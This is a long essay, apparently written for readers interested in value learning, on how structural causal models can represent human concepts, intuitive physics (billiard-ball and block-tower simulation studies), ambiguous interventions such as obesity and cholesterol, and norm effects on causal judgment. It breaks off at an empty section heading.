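McCloskey and Glucksberg conclude from people's changing answers that natural categories are fuzzy sets, but people would also change their answers if they drew a sharp line in a slightly different place each time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that anyone treats category membership as a matter of degree. A modeler can represent shifting lines in an SCM by adding one variable for the speaker and another for the occasion. These variables don't cover a person who says there is no right answer about whether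 bookends are furniture, because any probability the modeler entered would represent doubt about a fact, and this person has no such doubt.

### Whether a category causes its features

A causal graph with a variable for "cup" also needs arrows between that variable and the cup's features. Lange and Kording note that machine learning researchers disagree about which way the arrows should point. Some treat categories as causes of the observed data, some treat the data as causes of the category, and others mix the two. Lange and Kording suggest that researchers disagree because the relation isn't causal.

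People seem to categorize animals and artifacts differently. In experiments that Frank Keil published in 1989, older children said that a raccoon was still a raccoon after doctors had made it look like a skunk, but that a coffeepot rebuilt as a bird feeder had become a bird feeder. The answers about the raccoon fit a graph in which a hidden nature causes the animal's looks, so changing the looks doesn't change the category. The answers about the coffeepot, which is more like a cup than the raccoon is, fit a graph with arrows from shape and use to the category, or a definition with no arrows at all.

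Variables that are related by definition cause trouble in an SCM. If width and depth determine by definition whether something is a cup, a model with separate variables for all three must still define an outcome for setting width to 40 cm, depth to 1 cm and "cup" to 1. Nobody has beliefs about what would happen then, because a tray-shaped cup contradicts the definition.

Experiments with invented categories suggest a way around this. In 2000, Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues told people about imaginary animals called roobans, which eat fruit. The fruit makes their feet sticky, which lets them climb trees and build nests. People thought an animal was less likely to be a rooban if it didn't eat fruit than if it didn't build nests in trees. Rehder concluded from his experiments on categories that it matters more whether the features fit together, so an animal with a cause but not its usual effect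 is a poor example. In both accounts, people judge membership from causal links among the features. A modeler could represent these links without adding a separate variable for the category.

For many predictions, the modeler can therefore keep the features and leave out the concept. Lange and Kording point out that a colander has the shape of a bowl but lets water through like a net. Anyone who knows that it has holes can predict that soup will drain out of it, whether or not they call it a bowl. Nothing is lost by leaving out a concept that is only a means of prediction, but people also care about some concepts for their own sake.

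### Cut-offs in concepts that people value

"Healthy" is one of these concepts, although it had only two values in the example of Hans. Suppose a clinic scores health from 0 to 100 and can afford one of two programs. Program A raises ten patients from 58 to 62, and program B raises ten patients from 20 to 50. If the clinic wants to make as many people healthy as possible, its choice depends on the score at which someone counts as healthy. With a cut-off of 60, A makes ten people healthy and B makes nobody healthy. With a cut-off of 45, B makes ten people healthy and A makes nobody healthy, because its patients were healthy already.

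Using degrees instead of a cut-off removes the sudden jump. If a patient's degree of health is the score divided by 100, A adds a total of 0.4 and B adds 3. But the modeler still has to choose a scale. This one counts every point equally, and somebody who cares mostly about whether patients can live independently may disagree.

The modeler could also keep every cut-off the person considers acceptable, as Kamp and Partee do for vague words, and prefer one program only if it does at least as well as the other on all of them. If the acceptable cut-offs run from 45 to 65, neither program meets this test. That result accurately represents someone who has never decided what "healthy" means, but the clinic still doesn't know which program to choose.

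An abstraction map from an AI's model to a person's has the same difficulty, because it must assign a value of the person's variable to every state of the AI's model, including the borderline ones. Borderline cases include human embryos for "person" and crabs in boiling water for "suffering". If these variables are binary, the modeler must classify each case one way or the other, even if the person whose values the AI is supposed to learn has never decided.

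## Billiard balls, falling towers and knowledge people cannot state

People who can't decide whether a vessel is a cup can usually say why, but they can say much less about how they know that a pile of dishes is about to fall. What they know about the dishes is part of their world model, but it is mostly perceptual. Psychologists study this kind of knowledge by asking people to make judgments by eye, such as whether one billiard ball caused another to go through a gate, or whether a tower of blocks will fall.

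### Would the ball have gone in anyway?

In *Eye-tracking causality*, Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues (2017) showed 30 people 18 clips in which ball A hits ball B, and B then goes through a gate or misses it. Ten people rated how much they agreed that A caused B to go through the gate or prevented it. Another ten rated whether B would have gone through if A had not been there, and the last ten rated only where B ended up.

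The researchers' counterfactual simulation model assumes that people judge the cause by imagining the scene without A:

1. Remove A, and start from the moment when the balls would have collided.
2. Let B roll on according to the laws of physics, but change its direction slightly at random at every time step, because people can't extrapolate a path exactly.
3. Repeat this many times and record whether B goes through the gate.
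4. Count the runs whose outcome differs from what happened in the clip.

The strength of the causal judgment is the share of runs with a different outcome:

P(A caused e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove A).

Here e is the actual outcome, e′ is the outcome without A, and S is what the person saw. Suppose B went through the gate. If B misses in 90 of 100 runs without A, the model's rating of A as the cause is 0.9. If B was heading for a gatepost and misses in half of those runs, the rating is 0.5, however hard A hit B.

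The calculation resembles a counterfactual in an SCM. Removing A is an intervention, and the rest of what the person saw carries over into the imagined case. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) lists the same components: a model that can generate events, interventions on that model, and a simulation of their consequences.

The simulated shares correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings of what would have happened without A. Those ratings predicted the other group's causal ratings, also with a correlation of 0.92. The causal ratings did not differ between cases where B only just went in and cases where it went in easily.

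Eye movements provide more direct evidence of simulation. Before the collision, 23% of the causal group's eye movements landed near the path that B would have taken without A, compared with 6% in the group that rated only where B ended up. Among the ten people in the causal group, a small sample, the model tended to fit people better the more they looked there (r = 0.79).

These people may have been asking what would happen without A, rather than what would have happened. *What would have happened?* separates the two questions by putting a block in front of the gate and having the block sometimes move during the clip. People can take that movement into account in a counterfactual judgment made afterward, but not in a prediction made beforehand. Their causal judgments depended on the counterfactual.

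The SCM-like part of the theory supplies the counterfactuals, but it doesn't determine what people mean by "caused". *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events* therefore adds questions, such as whether A changed how the outcome came about and whether A would have been sufficient for it. A modeler has to find out how much weight people give to each question.

### Will the tower fall?

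In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) propose that people have an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in video games. They showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked how likely each tower was to fall. Their model moves every block by a random amount, typically 20% of a block's shorter side, and adds a push about as strong as a light tap. It then simulates gravity and outputs the average share of blocks that fall.

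A single block shows why the random shifts matter. Suppose a 10 cm cube sits partly over an edge, with its center 1 cm on the safe side. In exact physics, the cube stays put. If an observer's error about its position has a standard deviation of 2 cm, the cube falls in 31% of simulations. An observer who runs five simulations will most often see it fall once or twice.

The model's answers correlated at 0.92 with people's average ratings. The correlation was only 0.64 when the model used exact physics, with no uncertainty about positions or forces. People judged one delicately balanced tower to be among the least stable, although it would have stood. The variation in their answers suggested that they ran about three to seven simulations per judgment.

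With the same settings, the model predicted the direction in which a tower would fall to within 45 degrees of people's average answer for 89% of towers. In another experiment, people judged whether red or yellow blocks were more likely to fall off a table when somebody bumped it. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with these judgments. Formulas that used only features such as the height of the stacks did worse in every experiment. *Mental Jenga* (Zhou, Smith and colleagues, 2023) applies the counterfactual simulation model, which was used for the billiard balls, to judgments about which blocks support others.

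A good fit still doesn't show what people are uncertain about. Battaglia and colleagues found that uncertainty about positions and about forces had similar effects on the predictions. *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference* instead treats the direction of gravity as uncertain, and reports that this captures people's judgments better than a fixed direction does. An SCM needs a noise term in particular equations, and people's ratings of towers may not determine which ones.

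### Evidence against a physics engine in the head

Anyone who estimates probabilities by counting simulations should avoid the conjunction fallacy seen in the Linda problem, because two events cannot happen together in more simulations than either one happens in. Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020) tested this with clips of a pink sphere falling toward a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew toward it. The clips stopped before the two could meet. On average, 60 people gave a 37% chance that the sphere would end up on the grass, but 45% that the cannonball would hit it and it would then end up on the grass. The same error appeared in two further experiments with different wording and different scenes. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports it in some new physical tasks but not in others.

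In *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply that people save effort by simulating only what seems relevant. The question about the grass doesn't mention the cannonball, so people may leave it out. Let s be the probability that they include it, H that the cannonball hits the sphere, and G that the sphere lands on the grass. Then the estimate for the grass is

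s × [P(H)P(G | H) + P(not H)P(G | not H)] + (1 − s) × P(G | not H).

Suppose the sphere is above the hole, the chance of a hit is 0.8, and the sphere lands on the grass with probability 0.7 after a hit and 0.1 otherwise. The correct probability that it lands on the grass is 0.58, and the correct probability that it is hit and then lands on the grass is 0.56. If people include the cannonball only half the time, their average estimate for the grass falls to 0.34, while their estimate for the conjunction stays at 0.56 because that question mentions the cannonball. The model reproduced the size of the fallacy and how it changed with the sphere's position, with s as its only fitted number.

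If this reply is right, people do simulate, but not always with the same model. Someone who watches the same clip twice may use a model with a cannonball for one question and a model without it for the other. An investigator who combines the answers may get a set that no SCM fits, as with the programs people seem to build for sports stories.

People also make errors that partial simulation doesn't obviously explain. *Limits on the use of simulation in physical reasoning* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2019) reports that people routinely lose track of which object is which and often reverse the order of important events. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) proposes that people also use rules of thumb, because simulation alone explains their behavior poorly in demanding or unfamiliar situations. Battaglia and colleagues had already allowed for rules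 of thumb where simulation would take too long. Combining the two is plausible, but the theory makes testable predictions only if it specifies when people switch between simulation and rules of thumb.

### Doing and saying

Older evidence that intuitive physics is inaccurate comes from drawings. In 1980, Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball after it leaves a curved tube lying flat on a table. The ball rolls in a straight line, but about a third of the students drew a curve, and about half drew one when the tube was a spiral. Battaglia and colleagues reply that most people in such studies typically answered correctly, and that people do better when they see or handle moving objects.

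*Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* compares how people draw the path of a ball released from a swinging pendulum with how they catch the ball or release it to hit a target. Their drawings had large errors that varied from person to person, but their performance in catching and releasing the ball was consistent with correct physics and imprecise perception.

Some people even hold beliefs that contradict how they perform a skill. When running to catch a ball, people control how their angle of gaze changes during its flight. Nick Reed, Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes reported in 2010 that most people couldn't describe this change. Some confidently chose descriptions that, if followed, would have made them miss the ball.

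People also overrate how well they can explain things. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people, starting with 16 graduate students in the first study, to rate their understanding of devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks on a scale from 1 to 7. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of some of the devices and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings for procedures, such as how to bake cookies, did not fall in the same way, so people aren't simply overconfident about everything they know.

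Rebecca Lawson found a similar gap in 2006 by asking people to complete a drawing of a bicycle and to pick the correct picture from several. More than 40% of people who didn't cycle regularly made mistakes about the frame, the pedals or the chain. Some ran the chain around both wheels, which would prevent the rider from steering. A causal graph based on such a drawing would have an arrow from the chain to the front wheel, even if the person who drew it rides a bicycle easily.

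### Knowing how and knowing that

Philosophers disagree about whether a skill like cycling consists of knowing facts. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that it doesn't. If acting intelligently always required thinking of a fact first, then thinking of the right fact, which can itself be done intelligently or stupidly, would require thinking of another fact, and so on without end. So some intelligent action must be possible without thinking of a fact first.

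Michael Polanyi, who summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell", used cycling as an example. Cyclists stay upright by turning in the direction they are falling. For a given lean, the sharpness of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a cyclist going twice as fast should turn a quarter as sharply. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning the rule doesn't teach anyone to ride.

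In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reply that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact about some way of riding, namely that it is a way to ride a bicycle. They reject Ryle's regress because people can use a fact without first thinking about it. Someone who knows that turning a knob opens a door just turns the knob. They also point out that knowing how to do something doesn't require being able to do it, since a ski instructor may know how to do a stunt that she can't perform herself.

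Their account requires the cyclist to think of the way of riding in a practical manner. Critics object that this practical way of thinking is just the skill under another name. For someone who wants to model a cyclist's beliefs, the dispute matters less than it may seem, because on either view the cyclist may be unable to put the knowledge into words. An SCM can describe the skill, as Polanyi's rule does, even if the cyclist never uses anything like its equations. But a model built from an interview may describe the bicycle as the person draws it instead of the one they ride.

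### Thousands of variables for one sentence

A modeler can write a physics simulator as an SCM. The billiard clips lasted 10 seconds at 30 frames per second, or 300 frames. Each ball needs two numbers for its position and two for its velocity, so two balls need 8 variables per frame and 2,400 per clip. The equations calculate each frame from the one before, with a noise term for B's direction. As with the dominoes, separate variables for each moment prevent loops. To represent the removal of A, the modeler can add a variable for whether A is on the table.

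When people say "A caused B to go in", they are talking about whether A was there and whether B went through the gate, not about B's velocity in frame 150. Translating from the detailed model to the coarse one is easy in this case, because B went in if its position crossed the line between the gateposts in any frame. An abstraction map can use this rule, and "remove A" means the same in both models.

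Other everyday words are harder to translate. A parent may worry that a pile of dishes is precarious even if it never falls, because that depends on what would happen across many slightly different futures. A variable for "precarious" would need an equation that summarizes many runs of the simulator, and someone would have to decide how strong a bump to include. Battaglia and colleagues had to write a separate rule of this kind for each question they asked. One rule computed the share of blocks that fall, and another computed the direction in which they land.

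Researchers can therefore solve this by fitting a simulator to what people do and adding rules that translate its states into the things people talk about. This captures knowledge that an interview would miss. But the researchers choose both the simulator and the rules, and the people whose knowledge it is supposed to represent can't confirm that the 2,400 variables are part of that knowledge.

### How people choose the level of detail

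Lange and Kording contrast two accurate accounts of a broken vase. In one, the impact creates stress, and cracks spread through countless molecules. In the other, the cat knocked the vase off the shelf.

In *Constructing causal stories*, Shin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how people's goals affect the detail they keep. In one experiment, a cube slid down a ramp and stopped at one of four positions. The cube and the ramp each had a color that indicated its friction, and both frictions affected where the cube stopped. Participants only had to predict whether the cube would cross a finish line between positions 2 and 3, which required just one of the colors, such as the cube's. The researchers then surprised them by asking exactly where each cube would stop.

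People usually knew the correct side of the line, but often not the exact position. After 16 predictions, they were right 64% of the time for the two positions next to the line and 52% of the time for the other two. Which positions people told apart depended on the goal. Another group saw essentially the same clips with the line between positions 3 and 4. When a cube stopped at position 2, this group was more likely to answer 3 than 1, the opposite of the usual error.

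Another experiment tested whether people had learned a causal story or just a link between colors and outcomes. The 239 participants saw only pictures from before and after the cube moved. For about half of them, the ramp faced the wrong way, so the cube seemed to have gone up it. Shin and colleagues then turned the ramp around and asked where the cube would end up with new combinations of cubes and ramps.

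| What the person's predictions implied | Had seen ordinary ramps | Had seen backward ramps |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes slide down ramps | 95 | 7 |
| Something unseen pushes cubes toward the finish line | 6 | 27 |
| Ramps push cubes upward | 0 | 45 |
| None of these consistently | 19 | 40 |

A model that infers one of these three stories correlated at 0.97 with people's choices. A model that only links features to outcomes reached 0.96, but it needed 16 adjustable numbers instead of 7. The feature model also could not reproduce how people who had seen backward ramps responded when the ramps turned around, which is better evidence for causal stories. People's own explanations were much less informative, since nearly half mentioned neither the cube nor the ramp and only 23% mentioned a mechanism such as friction or force.

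An SCM could also represent a coarse story the way the causal model does, by keeping the friction of both the cube and the ramp but treating people as much less certain about the one they didn't need. In the best-fitting version, the noise was 1.00 for the irrelevant friction and 0.09 for the relevant one. A modeler could therefore keep one detailed graph and change only the noise. But the researchers supplied the three stories themselves, and their model doesn't explain how people decide which variables to include. Shin and colleagues also consider SCMs poorly suited to details of space and time, and find it unclear how physics engines could represent more abstract knowledge.

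They describe related work by David Kinney and Tania Lombrozo, who propose that people simplify a causal model as long as the simpler version keeps the information they need for their decisions. Kinney and Lombrozo also found that people can infer what someone values from how detailed that person's causal explanation is. An AI could use the same clue, but it would have to know the person's goal at the time. If it learned someone's model while they were predicting finish-line crossings, it might conclude that the ramp's friction doesn't matter to them. That would be a mistake if they later had to put a glass on the table just beyond where the cube will stop.

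## Obesity, cholesterol and causes that can be changed in several ways

A simplified causal story may leave out how somebody would change the cause. "Obesity shortens life" doesn't mention diet, exercise or surgery, which can affect health differently even when they lead to the same weight. An SCM with a variable for obesity must still have one result for do(obesity = x), and researchers have argued since 2008 about whether there is one. The problem remains if we replace obesity with an exact measurement, so it isn't due to "obese" being a vague word like "cup".

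### The dispute over obesity

Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, criticize studies that compare death rates among people with different body mass indexes (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters). Their objection concerns consistency, the condition that if a person received treatment a, their observed outcome Y equals Y(a), the outcome they would have if somebody gave them a. This requires Y(a) to be a single outcome. Hernán and Taubman argue that for BMI it isn't, because the studies don't specify how anyone would change BMI, and different methods may lead to different outcomes even if the same person ends up with the same BMI.

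Suppose a man with a BMI of 32 has a 10% chance of dying within ten years. His chance would be 6% if he reached a BMI of 25 through exercise, 8% if he reached it through diet, and 12% if he reached it through heavy smoking, which suppresses appetite. A study compares him with similar people whose BMI is 25, of whom 40% exercise, 30% diet and 30% smoke. Their death rate is 8.4%, which differs from his risk under each of the three methods. In a town where 60% exercise, 30% diet and 10% smoke, the death rate for people with the same BMI of 25 would be 7.2%.

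The economist John DiNardo made a similar point about the diet drug Redux in a 2007 passage quoted in Healthcare Economist's *john dinardo hates freakonomics* (2008). Experts blamed the heart problems of people who took Redux on the drug's side effects, not on their lower weight. DiNardo concluded that it makes more sense to discuss the effect of Redux or of exercise than the effect of obesity.

Pearl replies in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) that this confuses a state with the means of bringing it about. In an SCM, do(obesity = x) stands for the smallest change that makes obesity equal x and leaves everything else alone. Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" adding 1% to the fat content of a certain muscle and letting the body respond. Diet and exercise also have other effects, but a modeler can represent these interventions separately, as do(diet) and do(exercise). Consistency is then a theorem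 that holds in every SCM rather than an assumption that a study might violate.

Pearl gives several reasons for wanting a quantity that doesn't depend on the means:

- Nobody can change the pressure in a tire without changing its temperature, its volume or the amount of air, but we still say that pressure affects how bumpy a ride is.
- By Hernán and Taubman's standard, blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, yet doctors measure it all the time.
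- Governments can ban cigarette advertisements more easily than smoking, but researchers want to know the effect of smoking itself, because it stays the same in places where people respond differently to advertising.
- If obesity had no effect on anything we care about, we could turn down a new drug whose only benefit was to reduce it, without studying any other treatment.

These arguments answer the objection about side effects, since Redux can damage the heart even if a lower weight is not harmful. But Pearl also assumes that "obesity" stands for a list of bodily factors, and accepts that BMI is only a rough proxy for them. A muscular person and a person with a lot of abdominal fat can have the same BMI, so Lady Nature's intervention would have to specify which tissue to change. Consistency is a theorem about SCMs, but it doesn't show that a model with a single variable for weight describes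 the body correctly.

Pearl reports that in 2016 Hernán questioned whether structural equations are always scientifically meaningful. Tyler VanderWeele then proposed that a hypothetical intervention is acceptable if the state of the universe and the laws of nature determine a unique outcome. But he noted that changing a town's temperature might also require changing its wind and air pressure. Pearl would hold those fixed and change only the temperature. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of three approaches to the subject, still uses obesity as its classic example of an ill-defined treatment. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) notes that researchers have regarded consistency as an axiom, a definition, a theorem and an assumption.

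### Two kinds of cholesterol

Cholesterol shows what can go wrong even without side effects. Doctors once thought that total cholesterol in the blood was an important cause of heart disease. According to *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), they tested this by assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered the total. Some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found that it reduced the disease. The total consists of harmful low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which is protective according to the American Heart Association. A diet can raise the total by raising either one.

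In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines work through a version with invented numbers. In their example, HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL is high in 40%, independently of each other.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 40% |
| high | low | medium | 10% |
| low | high | medium | 80% |
| high | high | high | 30% |

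Setting total cholesterol to medium leads to a 10% chance of heart disease if HDL is the high part and an 80% chance if LDL is. In the population as a whole, 48% of people have heart disease, so this intervention could lower or raise the risk. Among people whose total is already medium, the figure is 61%, because most of them have high LDL. A randomized trial would also produce a single number, but that number would depend on the drug or diet used, and the results would not show this.

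A linear example makes the pattern clearer. Let a risk score be

risk = 0.02 × LDL − 0.03 × HDL,

and raise total cholesterol by 10. If the whole increase is LDL, the score rises by 0.2. If it is all HDL, the score falls by 0.3, and if it is half of each, the score falls by 0.05. In general, if a share s of the increase is LDL, the score changes by 0.5s − 0.3, which is zero when s is 0.6. "Raise total cholesterol by 10" therefore names a family of interventions, one for each value of s.

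Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves when a linear model avoids this problem. Huang studies averages over geographic areas, such as the mean income of a county, but the reasoning is the same. Suppose that part i has weight wᵢ and effect βᵢ, and that an intervention changes it by sᵢ. The intervention on the average has a definite effect b only if

Σ wᵢβᵢsᵢ = b Σ wᵢsᵢ

for every permitted pattern of changes. If all patterns are permitted, every part must have the same effect. If somebody may only change all the parts by the same amount, there is always a definite effect, namely the weighted average of the separate ones. For cholesterol this is the average of 0.02 and −0.03, or −0.005 per unit, which gives the −0.05 for equal parts.

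The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Spirtes and Scheines change their numbers so that a medium total gives a 30% chance of heart disease whichever part is high. The total then has a definite effect on heart disease, but not on another disease that depends on HDL alone. Similarly, a wrestler who has to weigh under 70 kg qualifies however they lost the weight, because the scale, like Pearl's tire, responds only to the total. But their chance of winning may depend on whether they lost fat, muscle or water. Whether do(weight) makes sense therefore depends on which effect a person has in mind.

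Even the direction of an arrow can depend on how somebody makes the change. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives an abstract model that fits two imaginary towns. In the first town, shops attract visitors, and in the second, visitors attract shops. Opening shops in the first town raises the average number of visitors across both towns, but opening them in the second does not. Bringing visitors to the second town raises the average number of shops, so no single arrow between the two averages is right.

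### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward has defined interventions more strictly than Pearl. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, an intervention on X, for the purpose of finding its effect on Y, must meet four conditions:

1. It alone determines X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. It doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
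3. Nothing that causes it also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. It leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

Let X be weight and Y length of life. Redux breaks the second condition because it damages the heart directly, and exercise breaks it because fitness helps even people who lose no weight. A diet that mostly healthy people choose breaks the third condition. A diet breaks the fourth if the dieters happen to stop smoking at the same time.

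In a model whose only variables are total cholesterol and heart disease, raising LDL and raising HDL can both satisfy all four conditions, so the conditions don't remove the ambiguity about cholesterol. Adding LDL and HDL as extra variables creates another difficulty. To test whether X directly causes Y, Woodward would hold every other variable in the model fixed, each by its own intervention, and then change X. This only works if each variable can be set separately. If LDL is 120 and HDL is 50, the total is 170, and nobody can change the total while holding LDL and HDL fixed.

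Beckers and Halpern give an example in which two variables overlap but neither is a total that includes the other. A picture has 100 × 100 pixels, and a coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half. If all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, then at least 2,500 in the left half are as well. Someone can set both counts together, within limits, but can't set one and leave the other free to take any value. Beckers and Halpern accept the coarse model as long as it allows only interventions that set both counts.

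An intervention needn't be something people can carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, although any force that moved the moon might also disturb the oceans directly and so violate the second condition. Woodward still accepts the causal claim, because Newton's theory predicts what would happen if only the moon's pull changed. But no theory describes turning a raven into a kitten while it remains the same animal. An equation can still include a variable whose change from "lizard" to "kitten" makes the animal warm-blooded. According to the encyclopedia entry, critics of such claims would prefer to name the genes responsible.

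### The economy, luck, upbringing and race

Many causes that people mention in conversation fit these conditions badly.

| Everyday cause | Why it is hard to set | What somebody could set instead |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | It combines jobs, wages, prices and much else, which have different effects | Interest rates, or the number of jobs in a town |
| Luck | Making somebody lucky already means giving them a good outcome | One chance event, such as which ticket wins |
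| Upbringing | It combines income, schooling, affection and neighborhood | The family's income, or the child's school |
| Race | It is unclear what would stay the same about the person | The name on a job application |

Like total cholesterol, "the economy" and "upbringing" can be changed in several ways. Someone who says a president lost because of the economy may mean prices or unemployment, and a policy that lowers one may raise the other. An SCM can include both prices and unemployment, but if "the economy" is only a summary of them, it can't also be a variable that is set separately.

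People tend to use the word "luck" for whatever they can't control or foresee, rather than for a combination of causes. An SCM represents these factors with noise terms. A modeler can change one of these terms, for instance by setting a coin flip to heads. But if "good luck" means whichever noise values lead to success, the claim that luck caused the success is true by definition.

Researchers disagree most sharply about race. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin think that claims about race as a cause are defective or unclear. For Pearl, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it, so sex is a cause of height whether or not anyone can change it. Both sides can agree about experiments in which researchers change only the name on a job application, but these measure the effect of what the employer believes about the applicant's race. *Proximal Inference for Indirect and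 Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025) similarly replaces chronic pain with the doctor's perception of it when studying opioid prescriptions. It is unclear how anyone would set a patient's chronic pain, but one can ask a doctor to treat the patient as having it or not. The question about perception is clearer but narrower, because it omits every effect of race or pain that does not pass through perception, and those effects may be most of what the speaker meant.

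### Checking the map and repairing the variable

An ambiguous intervention also affects whether a person's model matches a more detailed one, because an abstraction map must preserve the effects of interventions. Suppose the detailed model contains LDL and HDL, and the person's model contains only the total and the risk score. LDL starts at 120 and HDL at 50. Raising LDL to 130 gives a total of 180 and a score of 1.1, while raising HDL to 60 gives the same total and a score of 0.6. The person's model has one score for a total of 180, so it can match at most one of these results. The map fails if the test includes both interventions but can pass if it includes only one, and choosing the right test requires knowing which interventions the person meant.

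There are four main repairs, which give different answers to what happens when total cholesterol rises by 10.

| Repair | Change in the risk score | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Split the variable | +0.2 for LDL, −0.3 for HDL | The person may never have heard of either |
| List the permitted ways, such as diets in which LDL makes up 70–80% of the increase | +0.05 to +0.10 | The model gives no answer for other diets |
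| Fix a mixture, such as a 70% chance that the increase is all LDL and a 30% chance that it is all HDL | +0.05 on average | In three cases out of ten, the score falls by 0.3 |
| Return a range | −0.3 to +0.2 | It doesn't show whether the increase is harmful |

Splitting the cholesterol variable in two, as medicine did, is the best repair when the aim is to predict heart disease. It describes a person's beliefs less well, because it replaces their variable with two that an expert chose. This matters little if the person cares about cholesterol only because of heart disease. It matters more for "upbringing", which people may value or resent as a whole and which could be split in many ways.

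Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, require the modeler to specify an "intervention kernel", which gives the probability of each detailed way of carrying out a coarse intervention. If doctors change total cholesterol only with a few diets that have similar effects on LDL and HDL, the kernel includes only those diets, and the coarse model has a smaller error than if it had to cover every diet. The model may then fail when somebody invents a new diet or drug.

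Statisticians already use random interventions for related reasons. *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects* (2026) points out that giving everyone a fixed treatment is often unrealistic or ill-defined, and instead studies changes in the probability that each person receives the treatment. These probabilities can come from data or from knowledge of a policy. For a person's beliefs about upbringing, they would probably have to come from that person.

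Pearl agrees that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" leads to a range instead of a single value. Giving a range adds the least to what the person said, but the range can be very wide. The range in the table assumes that neither kind of cholesterol falls. If LDL rises by 30 and HDL falls by 20, the total still rises by 10, but the score rises by 1.2, and larger swings would raise it further. A range therefore also needs a list of the permitted ways to make the change. The alternative is to check whether the ways lead to different outcomes. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) uses the term "treatment-variation irrelevance" for the condition that comparable versions of a treatment lead to the same outcome. These versions can include different starting times.

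### Whether people have a default way in mind

If people usually had one way of changing weight in mind, a modeler could use it and avoid choosing among the repairs. Researchers don't seem to have tested this directly, but there is some indirect evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most natural interpretation of causal claims makes "if Ann weighed less, she would live longer" true only if every intervention that lowered her weight would lengthen her life. Few people would reject the sentence because Ann could also lose weight by having a leg amputated. They seem to ignore such unusual ways of losing weight, but this doesn't tell us whether they are thinking of diet or exercise.

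Other evidence suggests that people imagine different ways of changing a cause when the description doesn't specify one. In Sloman and Lagnado's rocketship experiment, students disagreed more about component A when the wording didn't say why B had stopped, presumably because some imagined that A had failed. Lange and Kording point out that when two billiard balls collide, one observer may say that the first launched the second, while another says that the second stopped the first. The observers may be imagining interventions on different balls.

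A researcher could test for a default by asking about several effects of the same cause. Suppose Ben thinks losing 10 kg through exercise would add three years to his life, and losing it through diet would add one. He says losing 10 kg in general would add two years, which fits an equal mixture of the two. He also thinks exercise would raise his mood by 4 points and dieting would lower it by 2. If he has the same mixture in mind, he should say that losing 10 kg would raise his mood by 1 point. If he says it would lower his mood by 2, he was probably thinking only of dieting this time, and no fixed mixture will represent what he means by losing weight.

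## The missing pens and the effect of norms on causal judgment

People can agree about what would follow from every possible change to a cause and still disagree about what caused a particular event. A well-known example is a story that Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008. The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take pens, although the receptionist has repeatedly emailed the professors to remind them of the rule. One Monday morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

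Participants agreed much more strongly that Professor Smith caused the problem than that the assistant did. An SCM of the story gives no reason for this. It needs one variable for each act and one for the problem, which occurs only if both people take a pen:

problem = min(professor takes a pen, assistant takes a pen).

Swapping the two people leaves the equation unchanged. If either of them had not taken a pen, the receptionist would have had one. Professors and assistants both typically take pens, so the probabilities don't distinguish them either. The only difference is that the professor broke a rule.

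*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes several follow-ups. When Jonathan Phillips and colleagues changed the story in 2015 so that professors were also allowed to take pens, participants were less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In 2009, Craig Roxborough and Jill Cumby kept the rule but told participants that professors always take pens and assistants never do. Most participants still named the professor, even though the assistant's act was the unusual one. Fiery Cushman and colleagues found in 2008 that people with opposing moral views on abortion and euthanasia also disagreed about what the people who carried them out had caused.

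*An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) is the largest replication. It gave 1,000 American adults one of five stories about Sam and Brook, including a version of the pen story. In another, a library has two copies of a new book. Sam and Brook each take one, and in some versions one or both steal their copy because they owe late fees. Participants rated their agreement that Sam caused the shortage on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating over all five stories was 5.5 if Sam had broken a rule and 3.0 if not.

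### A ranking of situations

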